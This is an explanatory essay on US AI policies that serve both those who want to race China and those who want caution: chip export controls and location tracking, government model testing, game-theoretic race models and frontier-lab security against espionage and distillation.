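# AI policies that serve both racing and caution, and how to classify them

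## What racing and caution mean in AI policy

Arguments about how the United States should govern artificial intelligence (AI) usually concern two aims, racing and caution. A policy counts as racing if its makers intend to reach more capable AI sooner than a rival, nearly always China, or to keep a lead over it. A policy counts as caution if its makers intend to lower the risk of serious harm from AI, even if that slows development. Several of the main American measures on AI have supporters on both sides, though commentators often classify politicians, companies and whole governments as favoring one or the other.

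On March 26, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted on the Chip Security Act, a bill that would let officials check where exported AI chips have ended up. The vote was 42–0 in favor, according to *UNANIMOUS*, from the office of the bill's sponsor, Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga. "This is about winning the AI Arms Race," said the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). The day before the vote, the hawkish advocacy group FDD Action had urged members to vote yes. Its *Action Alert* (2026) described the country as locked in an arms race with the Chinese Communist Party and advanced chips as the country's crown jewels.

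The Center for AI Safety Action Fund endorsed the same bill. Its sister organisation, the Center for AI Safety, is best known for a one-sentence statement in 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The endorsement is about chip smuggling and mentions none of these risks. It cites an estimated 140,000 advanced chips, worth $5–7 billion, diverted to China in 2024 alone, some of them to run missile simulations for the Chinese military. A hawk could make the same argument. The group's more usual reasoning is in its *Action Fund Policy Priorities*, where keeping chips "in the right hands" is a condition for developing AI safely. But the group also asks there for federal money to keep American chipmaking competitive with China's, so even an organisation founded on worry about AI is hard to place on one side.

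### Two aims

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives the closest published definition of racing. In the paper, AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can act on its own over long periods and matches the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. A state races if its actions on advanced AI aim mainly to speed up its own development so that it reaches AGI before anyone else. Such a state's priorities are therefore to avoid slowing itself down, whether by regulation or voluntary restraint, and to try to slow its competitors.

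Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a race more narrowly than ordinary usage does. They hold that a race needs a finish line, in this case AI powerful enough to let its owner dominate everyone else, and they remark that there is no such thing as a GDP race. American politicians use the term more loosely. Donald Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which implies a finish line, but he has also insisted that America leads China and will keep leading, which does not imply one. Racing in the wider sense covers both competing to reach a finish line and competing to stay ahead.

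People who favour racing often accept that AI is dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct their reasoning as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. Suppose that two countries get 3 points each if neither races and 2 each if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Racing then earns a country more points whether its rival holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 0). So both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3. Only the order of the numbers matters. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this model, arguing that racing raises catastrophic risks for the winner too and that a country's own choice affects whether its rival races.

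The literature on caution is less tidy, because people favor caution for many different reasons. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of points on which AI researchers from around the world agree, takes a fairly mild position that racing may run against the shared interests of people, businesses and countries "if it involves cutting corners on risk management". Given that condition, someone who is cautious in this sense does not object to fast progress itself.

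The most important part of the definition is the willingness to give up speed for safety. Hardly anyone opposes safety that requires no sacrifice, so accepting it doesn't show whether someone favors racing or caution. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe racing as a willingness to give up some safety for a competitive advantage, and caution is a willingness to make the opposite trade. A measure that requires neither trade can serve both aims.

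### Forecasts and sales

People who expect very powerful AI within a few years may favor either racing or caution. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find four assumptions behind the case for racing: AGI is feasible soon, sole control of it would bring decisive superiority, a nation's security depends on who gets it, and somebody else is racing or soon will be. But short forecasts also drive the case for caution. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) starts from the view that AGI may be a few decades away or much less, and that systems far cleverer than humans could follow quickly. Its three authors conclude that the United States should avoid provoking a race, because the country might lose, start a war, or help bring about AI that nobody controls. In their earlier paper, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant all four assumptions for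 much of their argument and still oppose racing.

A government that expects no AGI for thirty years may still have reasons both to race and to be cautious. It may want better military AI than China by next year, and it may worry that current models could teach amateurs dangerous chemistry.

Commercial interest is harder to separate, because companies with something to sell use the language of both racing and caution. Nvidia, the American firm that designs the leading AI chips, belongs to the Semiconductor Industry Association, which opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, recalled Nvidia's representatives reacting in technical talks with "yeah, of course we can do this". His account comes from an interview in MIT Technology Review, relayed by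 Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. If Foster's memory is right, the industry's public doubts reflected something other than engineering concerns. A firm may want fewer conditions on its exports without having any view on whether AI should arrive sooner or later.

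Sales to China show the difference more clearly. In January 2026 Mast's committee voted 42–2 for a separate bill to require licences for exports of certain chips. Roll Call (2026) noted that the proposal had a prominent opponent in the White House, and that Trump had said he would allow sales of Nvidia AI chips to China. Defenders of the sales argued that the permitted chips are not the most advanced and that buying them keeps Beijing dependent on American technology (Axios, *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee*, 2026). This is a racing argument, even though a simple reading of racing would rule out selling a rival the hardware it lacks. The argument also suits the commercial interests of chip exporters, so outsiders cannot always tell whether the person making it is motivated by racing or by commerce.

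The same goes for domestic rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) traces how politicians and industry leaders have invoked an arms race since 2022 to resist regulation. A critic quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) goes further and calls the US–China race largely a fiction, promoted by people who stand to gain investment and permissive rules from it. That may be so, but an argument that benefits the people making it can still be sincere or correct. It makes sense to treat commercial interest as a third motive, which may favour racing, caution or neither.

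### The technology and the agencies

A modern AI model consists mostly of numbers called model weights, which a computer adjusts bit by bit during training until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on suitable chips without paying to train it, which makes them an obvious target for spies. The companies that train the most capable models are called frontier labs, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These labs need a great deal of compute, the computing power used to train and run models, which comes from warehouses full of specialised chips. Rendall and colleagues observe that larger amounts of data and compute have produced steadily better AI for at least a decade.

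American firms design the best of these chips. Chris McGuire, a former US official quoted by FDD Action, estimated that they were about five times as powerful as the best from Huawei, China's leading designer, and expected the gap to reach seventeen times by 2027. This lead explains the interest in export controls, which require a government licence to send listed goods or technology abroad. Such controls can also apply after the first sale. The licensing bill of January 2026, for example, also covered re-export from one foreign country to another and transfers within a single country.

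The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the export controls. It decides on licence applications and pursues people who ship without a licence. FDD Action says BIS cannot keep up, citing a Financial Times report that more than $1 billion in controlled Nvidia chips reached China over three months in 2025.

A different part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests models. It began as the AI Safety Institute and took its present role in June 2025. In 2026 it acquired another official name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the federal government adopted "super intelligence" as its word for AI in general, a change Terrill (2026) describes in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*. CAISI cannot license or ban anything. It signs voluntary agreements with developers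 and examines their models for dangerous abilities, chiefly in hacking, biology and chemical weapons. ExecutiveGov reported in May 2026 that CAISI had finished more than 40 evaluations, and that developers often supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that testers could better see what the models can do.

The center's duties combine the two aims. Its mission page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, from its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists those safety tests alongside assessments of how the United States compares with its competitors. It also lists guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. According to ABC News's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), by November 2026 the center had no permanent leader and its staff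 were reporting to the White House.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and defends the government's most sensitive networks, joined the work in June 2026. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also known as Executive Order 14409, gives the NSA's director the final say on which models have cyber abilities advanced enough to count as covered frontier models. Developers may then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. A presidential memorandum of the same week, summarised in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also directs the NSA's AI Security Center to help industry secure its data centres and most advanced technology.

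### Measures that serve both aims

Four tools account for most of the overlap between the camps:

- Protecting AI labs from espionage means making it harder for spies and thieves to copy model weights or learn how a lab trains its models.
- Testing for biological and cyber risk means having government experts find out whether a model could help someone make a pathogen or break into computer systems.
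- Location verification is any method of checking that a chip is in the country its export licence names.
- Limits on compute restrict who may buy or rent large amounts of computing power, or how much of it they may use.

A dual-serving policy advances both racing and caution, so supporters of either can back it. Similarly, a separate cycle lane on a narrow, busy road appeals to cyclists because cars frighten them and to drivers because bicycles hold them up. Both groups can support the lane without changing their minds about each other.

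Cyclists and drivers come into conflict when the council decides where to put the lane. Taking space from the road gives cyclists a wide lane but slows drivers down, while squeezing the lane onto the verge keeps the road clear for drivers but leaves cyclists cramped. The lane's position is a deciding setting, meaning a design choice within a dual-serving policy on which the two aims conflict. The colour of the tarmac is also a design choice, but it isn't a deciding setting because nobody's support depends on it.

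Whether government testing of AI models serves racing or caution depends partly on whether a bad result can stop a release. Tests that inform the developer without slowing the release suit racing, while tests that can delay it suit caution. Executive Order 14409 is on the racing side in this respect, since it makes participation voluntary and rules out using its testing provisions to create any mandatory licence or clearance for new models. The Congressional Research Service treats this as something Congress could still revisit.

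Legislators sometimes vote on a policy before anyone has decided its details. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's version of the act allows several ways to check on chips, from periodic inspections to location signals, and leaves the choice to the Commerce Department. Legislators who vote unanimously for such a bill agree to have a policy, but much of its content is still undecided.

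The overlap between racing and caution makes it hard to judge the very common claim that the United States is racing. Evidence for the claim includes Trump's slogans and the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, which has "Winning the Race" in its title. Evidence against it includes chip sales to the supposed opponent and an episode, mentioned by the Congressional Research Service, in which the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Counting measures will not settle the question, because a racing government and a cautious one could both guard the labs, test the models, track the chips and restrict compute. Whether a government is racing might depend instead on what its officials intend, what their policies bring about or how they fix the deciding settings, and these can give different answers.

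## Why opposed camps back the same measures

People can agree on a rule while disagreeing about why they want it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an incompletely theorized agreement. He was writing mainly about courts, where judges with different philosophies of law often reach the same ruling. Stix and Maas brought the idea into AI policy in *Bridging the Gap* (2021).

Stix and Maas propose that two groups of AI researchers put aside their argument over which danger matters more and work together on policies both want, such as rules on military AI and measures against AI-made disinformation. One group worries about present harms such as biased algorithms, and the other about far more capable systems in later decades, so the divide is different from the one between racing and caution. Stix and Maas recommend this approach when the underlying disagreement looks intractable and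 the practical problem is urgent. One of their precedents is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments supported despite having very different ideas about the source of rights.

The dispute between racing and caution meets both conditions fairly well. Nobody is about to settle how dangerous superhuman AI would be, and smugglers are moving chips now. But the groups Stix and Maas had in mind shared the goal of responsible AI. Someone who wants America to build superhuman AI first has less in common with someone who wants nobody to build it soon.

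Stix and Maas acknowledge that such agreements have weaknesses. Because the parties don't discuss their reasons, they don't know where their agreement ends, and it may collapse when the technology changes or a new question comes up. Settling early on one policy may also cut short a conversation that would have led both parties to a better one. Stix and Maas consider agreement on a vague principle the worst result. Agreeing on "responsible AI development" commits the parties to much less than agreeing on a certification scheme with named tests. The Chip Security Act falls in between, because it requires checks on chips but leaves the method open.

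In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle gave a less flattering account of why unlikely allies support the same rule. Lee's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* explains the title. Bootleggers, who sold illegal liquor, favoured a ban on Sunday alcohol sales because it removed their legal competitors for a day. Baptists favoured it because they thought drinking on the Sabbath was evil. The bootleggers' financial interest alone might not have got the ban through the legislature, but the Baptists supplied a moral case for it. In a passage reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2025), Yandle wrote that industry and labour want regulators to provide "protection from competition, from technological change, and from losses".

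In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle called his theory crude, though other scholars had by then applied it to subjects ranging from antitrust to trade treaties. He also held that social regulation lasts when two distinctly different groups both demand it, a line quoted in Rick Reviews Books' *Author Interview* (2014).

Both camps in AI policy are closer to Baptists than to bootleggers. Most China hawks, like the cautious, have a public cause and no financial stake. The bootleggers are companies. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and gains if DeepSeek cannot buy enough chips, while Nvidia would profit from selling it more.

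The two theories differ about when a coalition will break. If the racing and caution camps have an incompletely theorized agreement, it should break over a question that the original policy left open, when each camp has to fall back on its own reasons. If they have a Yandle-style coalition, it can break without any new question because one partner stops needing the rule, as a bootlegger would if he got a licence and opened a bar.

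A break much like the one Yandle describes has already happened over chips. Phenomenal World (2025) argues that a consensus which put national security above selling key technology to rivals was breaking down, partly because American technology companies had reached the limits of what they could earn under the controls and were looking abroad. Congress has moved the other way. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, July 2026) describes plans to add three bipartisan chip bills, including the Chip Security Act, to the Senate's annual defence bill. The Trump administration had by then loosened controls and allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China.

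### The camps' own words

The campaign for the Chip Security Act shows how closely the opposed camps can resemble each other. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* includes the headings "AI Chips Decide the AI Race" and "The Chip Security Act Makes America More Competitive". The group compares selling advanced chips to China with selling it F-35 fighters. It argues that a lead in chips compounds into a broader economic lead, and that tracking chips would let American firms export more because officials could approve sales without enabling large-scale smuggling. A reader unfamiliar with the group's history could mistake the document for a trade association's, although it also accuses Nvidia of being willing to "say anything to keep selling chips".

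The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* (2026) made the hawkish case eleven days after the committee vote. It quotes John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House select committee on China, as saying that China "will do whatever it must to catch up". The select committee recommended the bill to "protect America's AI dominance". The safety group promises that with location checks "American AI stays dominant globally".

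Sunstein's idea would lead us to expect two camps that reach the same conclusion for different reasons. Here the camps also state the same reasons, and only the rest of their programmes distinguishes them. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), in which another economist applies Yandle's theory to a career spanning several administrations, suggests this is because the kind of moral argument that wins varies dramatically from one administration to the next. Under an administration whose AI plan has "Winning the Race" in its title, a group that wants votes has good reason to talk about winning. It may also believe what it says, since a cautious person can consistently want America to stay ahead.

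Still, when a group argues for a measure using its allies' reasons, it makes it harder for them to see when it will stop supporting their goals. A legislator who voted for chip tracking to win the AI race may feel misled when the same group asks for rules that would slow American labs.

Some cautious writers support the same measures as advocates of racing without adopting their language. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (TheZvi) agrees with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about export controls, but objects to Amodei's commitment to racing and thinks an "aggressively adversarial framing" of relations with China will not lead anywhere good. His support for the controls is a clear example of an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on a measure without agreeing on the reasons for it.

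### The argument that a lead buys time

Cautious people have their own reason to want America ahead, since a lead provides time for safety work. Amodei made this argument in an interview with ChinaTalk in early 2025. He said that if America and China are level at every stage, neither has much reason to stop, and anyone who proposes safety legislation in America will be told that China would then jump ahead. He thinks this objection is correct. But if America were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months making its own systems safe and still be in front.

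A country can extend its lead by speeding up or by holding its rival back. Speeding up leaves less time to be careful, so Amodei prefers to hold China back with export controls, although he expects some acceleration will be needed too. He says the plan "may be futile" and that there are "real trade-offs."

Amodei gives a different reason in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, written at about the same time. He writes that if China gets millions of chips, both America and China will have AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost everything, and China may pull ahead by devoting more of its talent and money to military uses. If China does not get them, only America and its allies will have such AI, at least for a while. Because AI can help build better AI, they might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. He does not mention spending part of the lead on safety. In the Senate that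 December, Chhabra (2025), speaking for Anthropic, likewise faulted the Biden administration for not acting decisively enough to "maintain and extend America's lead in AI".

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) gives both reasons. The company thinks that America and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they tightened chip controls and stopped Chinese labs from copying American models' abilities. Such a lead would keep an authoritarian government from setting the rules for AI. It would also avoid a close race, in which labs would feel pressure to release models without prudent safety measures and governments would hesitate to regulate. Amodei likewise told Axios, according to Finviz, that cutting off China's chip supply would give America "the time and the buffer to deal with these dangers properly".

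### A model of the race

Whether a lead makes a race safer is partly a mathematical question. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, which is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

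The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity and ranges from 0, when the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities, and call the gap between the best team and the second-best Δ. Armstrong and colleagues look for an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone. The leading team's safety level is then

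*s* = Δ / *e*

with a maximum of 1.

The formula follows from the second-best team's choice. To overtake a leader whose safety level is *s*, it has to cut its own safety below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth less than *s* − Δ to it. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*), the chance that the leader succeeds multiplied by what that success is worth to the follower. These two amounts are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*. If the leader were any more careful, the follower would do better to overtake it with a more dangerous project.

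With enmity at 0.5, a small and a large lead work out as follows.

| | Small lead | Large lead |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's capability | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Follower's capability | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Lead (Δ) | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Leader's safety level (Δ/0.5) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Chance of disaster | 80% | 20% |

In the small-lead case, the leader's score is 0.9 − 0.2, or 0.7. The follower could beat that by cutting its safety level below 0.1, but its AI would then work less than one time in ten. If it doesn't overtake, its expected payoff is 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1, so it has no reason to overtake. A lead four times as large makes the leader four times as safe, and any lead of 0.5 or more makes it completely safe.

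This is the best theoretical support for the idea that a lead gives a lab time, but it depends on the teams knowing how large the lead is. Armstrong and colleagues also consider a case where no team knows any team's capability, even its own. In that case every team chooses the same level of safety, however large the lead is. Anthropic estimates that American models are at least several months ahead of Chinese ones but calls such estimates necessarily uncertain, and a lab that does not trust the estimate may not dare to use those months.

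Ignorance can make disaster less likely, though. With two teams, enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if no team knows any capabilities, including its own, and about 67% if every team knows them all, because teams that know they are close skimp on safety. When capabilities are public, adding teams also raises the risk, since it shrinks the average gap between first and second place. With five teams, the chance of disaster is about 83%.

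### Rivals who can steal or attack

The follower in this model can compete harder or let the leader win, but it cannot steal the leader's work or bomb its data centres. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) allows for theft and bombing. It examines a race to artificial superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly every mental task. Katzke and Futerman adopt the two assumptions they think the case for racing rests on: that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this.

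On these assumptions, a government that sees its rival getting close to superintelligence has reason to fear for its survival, because the rival's AI might soon be able to disable its nuclear deterrent. It might therefore attack the rival's chip factories or data centres first, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, and hope to keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the leader to avoid this danger. Its rivals might not have realised what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race to win. It might keep its project secret, which is unlikely given the size of the data centres. Or its rivals might believe they can still win, which requires a race so close that the leader has no time to spare for safety.

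If Rendall and colleagues are right, a lead long enough to be useful for safety is also long enough to provoke an attack. Better security does not remove the problem, because a rival that cannot keep up by stealing the leader's model weights may turn to force. They add that an AI race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war.

Katzke and Futerman also doubt that the time would help much. They argue that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage only if it improved extremely fast, because otherwise other countries could keep pace or intervene. When AI improves that fast, methods that controlled one system may fail on the next, and researchers have very little time to invent new ones. Two years of warning would help less if the dangerous period lasted only a few weeks. Even a well-controlled superintelligence would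 give the few people in charge of it enormous power over their own country, and a lead over China would not prevent that.

Governments might see all this and race anyway. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not. If it thinks the two outcomes are equally bad, it will build. A reliable agreement with China could change that decision by bringing the 20% below 10%.

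They believe such an agreement is possible because the race is a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The printed table appears to swap the 2 and the 0, which would contradict the text.) A country therefore gains by racing only if its rival races too, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct, it gains by racing whatever its rival does. With these numbers, a country does better to hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so inspections would not have to be perfect. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to explore how self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

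The numbers are only an illustration, and the conclusion depends on whether governments see a shared halt as so much better than a race. Katzke and Futerman's argument is also limited to a race to superintelligence, which they distinguish from the more common American aim of keeping a general technological advantage over China. They say a country can pursue that advantage without racing to superintelligence, and they list monitoring devices on chips among the ways to verify a treaty. A reader could therefore accept their whole argument and still support chip tracking. The argument counts more heavily against Anthropic's plan to lead in the most capable models at a time when the company expects AI to transform the world within a few years.

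### Spending the lead on speed

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, the leading team uses its whole lead for safety because its capability is fixed and it wants only to win without causing a disaster. A real lab could instead use its lead to train a stronger AI system or win customers. Anthropic wants America to lead in domestic adoption and worldwide sales as well as in AI models, and its plan does not set aside any part of the lead for safety work.

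A further difficulty is that labs rather than countries train frontier models, and the American labs are also racing one another. Suppose two American labs have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.85, a Chinese lab has 0.7, and all three have enmity of 0.5. The leader's safety level depends on the 0.05 gap between the two American labs, which makes it 0.1. If export controls push the Chinese lab down to 0.3, the leader's safety level stays the same. The Chinese lab could matter again if the American labs minded losing to each other much less than China minded losing to either, but in the paper all teams have the same enmity.

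Amodei argues in the ChinaTalk interview that one law can bind all Western companies, but no authority can bind both America and China. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposes that such a law require independent testers to examine every model above a certain level of compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. He wants these rules alongside tighter export controls.

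That position is coherent and answers the objection about speed, but only if both halves of it are adopted. Export controls without binding rules at home give the racing camp its lead but leave the cautious camp hoping that the labs will use it well. That is largely the situation now, because Executive Order 14409 keeps testing voluntary. An incompletely theorized agreement would probably break down over binding rules too. The camps can agree on how to get a lead without discussing what it is for, but a bill to make testing compulsory would force them to discuss it.

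### Making a rival race harder

Export controls may also make China try harder. Phenomenal World judges that the Biden-era limits on chips were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. Anthropic argues that Beijing's big chip programmes, such as Made in China 2025, began years before the controls, and that Chinese AI executives say a shortage of compute is one of their main constraints. Amodei also denies that the controls were the main reason for DeepSeek's innovations.

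None of this is conclusive. The early programmes show that China wanted its own chips anyway, but the controls could still have added urgency. The executives presumably want the controls lifted, so they have a reason to complain. Anthropic has a commercial interest in keeping a competitor short of chips. Both sides may well be right, since a country can try harder and still fall further behind.

Under the formula *s* = Δ/*e*, holding a rival back makes the leader safer only if the lead grows by a larger proportion than the enmity does. Suppose that new controls raise the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but double enmity from 0.4 to 0.8. The leader's safety level then falls from 0.5 to 0.375, even though its lead has grown by half. The paper gives every team the same enmity, but only the follower's enters the calculation, so the relevant change in enmity from chip controls is how much worse an American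 victory comes to look to Beijing. In a statement that Chow quotes, China's embassy in Washington responded to the three chip bills of July 2026 by telling the United States to stop "weaponising" trade and technology and to stop "blocking and hobbling Chinese companies", but an angry statement is a poor measure of how much enmity the controls have added.

The cautious case for export controls also depends on when the most dangerous systems are expected. Asked about Nvidia's argument that controls create customers for its Chinese competitor Huawei, Amodei conceded that China would probably catch up in chips over 10 to 15 years. He thought this almost irrelevant, because he expected the critical period to come by 2030 at the latest. A cautious person who shares that forecast has a fair case for the controls. For someone who expects the most dangerous systems around 2040, the lead would probably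 be gone by then and China would be making its own chips.

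## Protecting AI labs from espionage

A lead over China is of little use if China can copy whatever the leading lab makes. People who want to win the race need the lead to last, as do people who hope to use it to work on safety, so both groups support better protection of the labs against theft.

### What spies can take

A thief who copies a frontier lab's model weights avoids the cost of training the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American nonprofit research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run the model, the thief needs only chips and a description of its structure, which he may be able to work out from the weights. Cautious people worry most that he can run it without the developer's safeguards or monitoring. By 2024, RAND counted at least one leading model,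 and arguably two, that had permanently leaked.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) considers training methods harder to protect than model weights, though it does not consider the effort hopeless. It describes the methods as spread across code, documents, messages, experiments and people's heads. An employee can give some of them away in a brief conversation, or by leaving a screen in view. RAND thinks most frontier developers may already take the more basic precautions.

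A rival can also copy a model's abilities without infiltrating the lab. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Labs routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions for customers. But Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude, Anthropic's model, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. A summary of the disclosure, *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale*, attributes over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek, which mostly targeted Claude's reasoning.

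*US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA also said that Chinese companies were distilling American frontier models. Their statement makes the accusation harder to dismiss as one company complaining about its competitors. But the number of exchanges doesn't show how much the Chinese models improved. Lichtenberg (2026) described the dispute as part of a long argument over where fraud ends and normal industry practice begins.

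Physical security doesn't prevent distillation, because the person copying the model is a customer. Anthropic's figures average nearly 700 exchanges per account, which a keen ordinary user might also reach. A lab can check its customers more carefully or sell to fewer of them, but it can't stop distillation entirely while it sells the public access to its model.

### Thirty-eight routes and five levels

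RAND's 2024 report is still the usual reference on lab security. It draws on interviews with 32 experts and lists 38 ways to get at model weights, in nine groups. These include software flaws, stolen passwords, eavesdropping, compromised suppliers, bribery, extortion, planting a spy among job applicants, distillation and military takeover. Attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods against real targets of some kind. Blocking most of them is not enough, because a lab with superb defences can still lose a model through a forgotten copy on a less secure machine.

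RAND then defined five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor logins, regular software updates |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
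| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Tight control of who can use the weights, two independent layers of defence |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading spy agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four layers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, eight layers |

The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed increasingly about the higher ones. Some thought the measures at level three would keep everybody out, while others thought nothing could seriously hinder a top state that had made a lab its priority. The upper half of the table is therefore informed judgement about attackers who rarely get caught. RAND wrote in 2024 that reaching level five was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the government's security agencies.

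### Where the labs stand

No lab publishes its security level, according to the talk *Security*, but outside assessments have been critical. In May 2026, *After Mythos*, from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), judged that most frontier companies' security left them vulnerable. A 2025 War on the Rocks article, which made a racing case for better protection, quoted a description of the leading labs as "the security equivalent of swiss cheese". It also cited a finding by the consultancy Gladstone AI that some attacks costing under $20,000 could paralyse a data centre.

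OpenAI has since recruited from the CIA and put turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices, according to a Financial Times investigation relayed by Constantin (2026) in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. Anthropic has hired former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its own employees, and told investors that people using false identities keep applying for its jobs. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need permission to enter the Superintelligence Lab's building.

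Recent cases give reason to worry about espionage against AI labs. In October 2026 the security firm Proofpoint described a China-aligned group that had posed as an Anthropic employee to steal the logins of AI policy experts (Stan, *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*, 2026). The same month an American court detained a former OpenAI engineer accused of planting a recording device (The Hacker News, *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Detained in Spy Device Case as Saudi Royal Contacts*, 2026). Prosecutors pointed to his contacts with a Saudi royal, so China may not be the only country to guard against.

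Vetting, turnstiles and staff monitoring mostly address the disloyal employee of level three. Level five is still a plan. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that includes security engineers from frontier labs, published a first draft of the requirements in March 2026, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues). The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The task force wants labs to be able to reach level five by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. Labs may be able to protect finished models sooner. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that proven technology is already good enough to build sites that protect models from advanced states, but these sites would only run finished models, and labs also need a secure place to train them.

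### What level five would cost

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* estimates that full-scale level-five facilities would cost "tens of billions" of dollars. Its author, Sella Nevo, who also led RAND's work on model weights, thinks the government should own the facilities and run them jointly with companies, much as it does the national laboratories. The sum is large but within reach for an industry that, according to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, invests hundreds of billions a year in data centres. IAPS adds that security costs less when builders include it from the start, and companies are building these data centres now.

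The slowdown in research may matter more. Under the draft standard, the weights sit in a sealed part of the network called a weight enclave. Researchers can't write and run code there interactively, as they normally would. Somebody has to test and sign every program first. Two people with the highest clearance must be present whenever anyone is in the secure area, and nobody may bring in a wireless device. Thiergart and colleagues reduce the slowdown by letting researchers and AI models quickly test new code elsewhere on the isolated network, as long as the experiments don't touch the weights.

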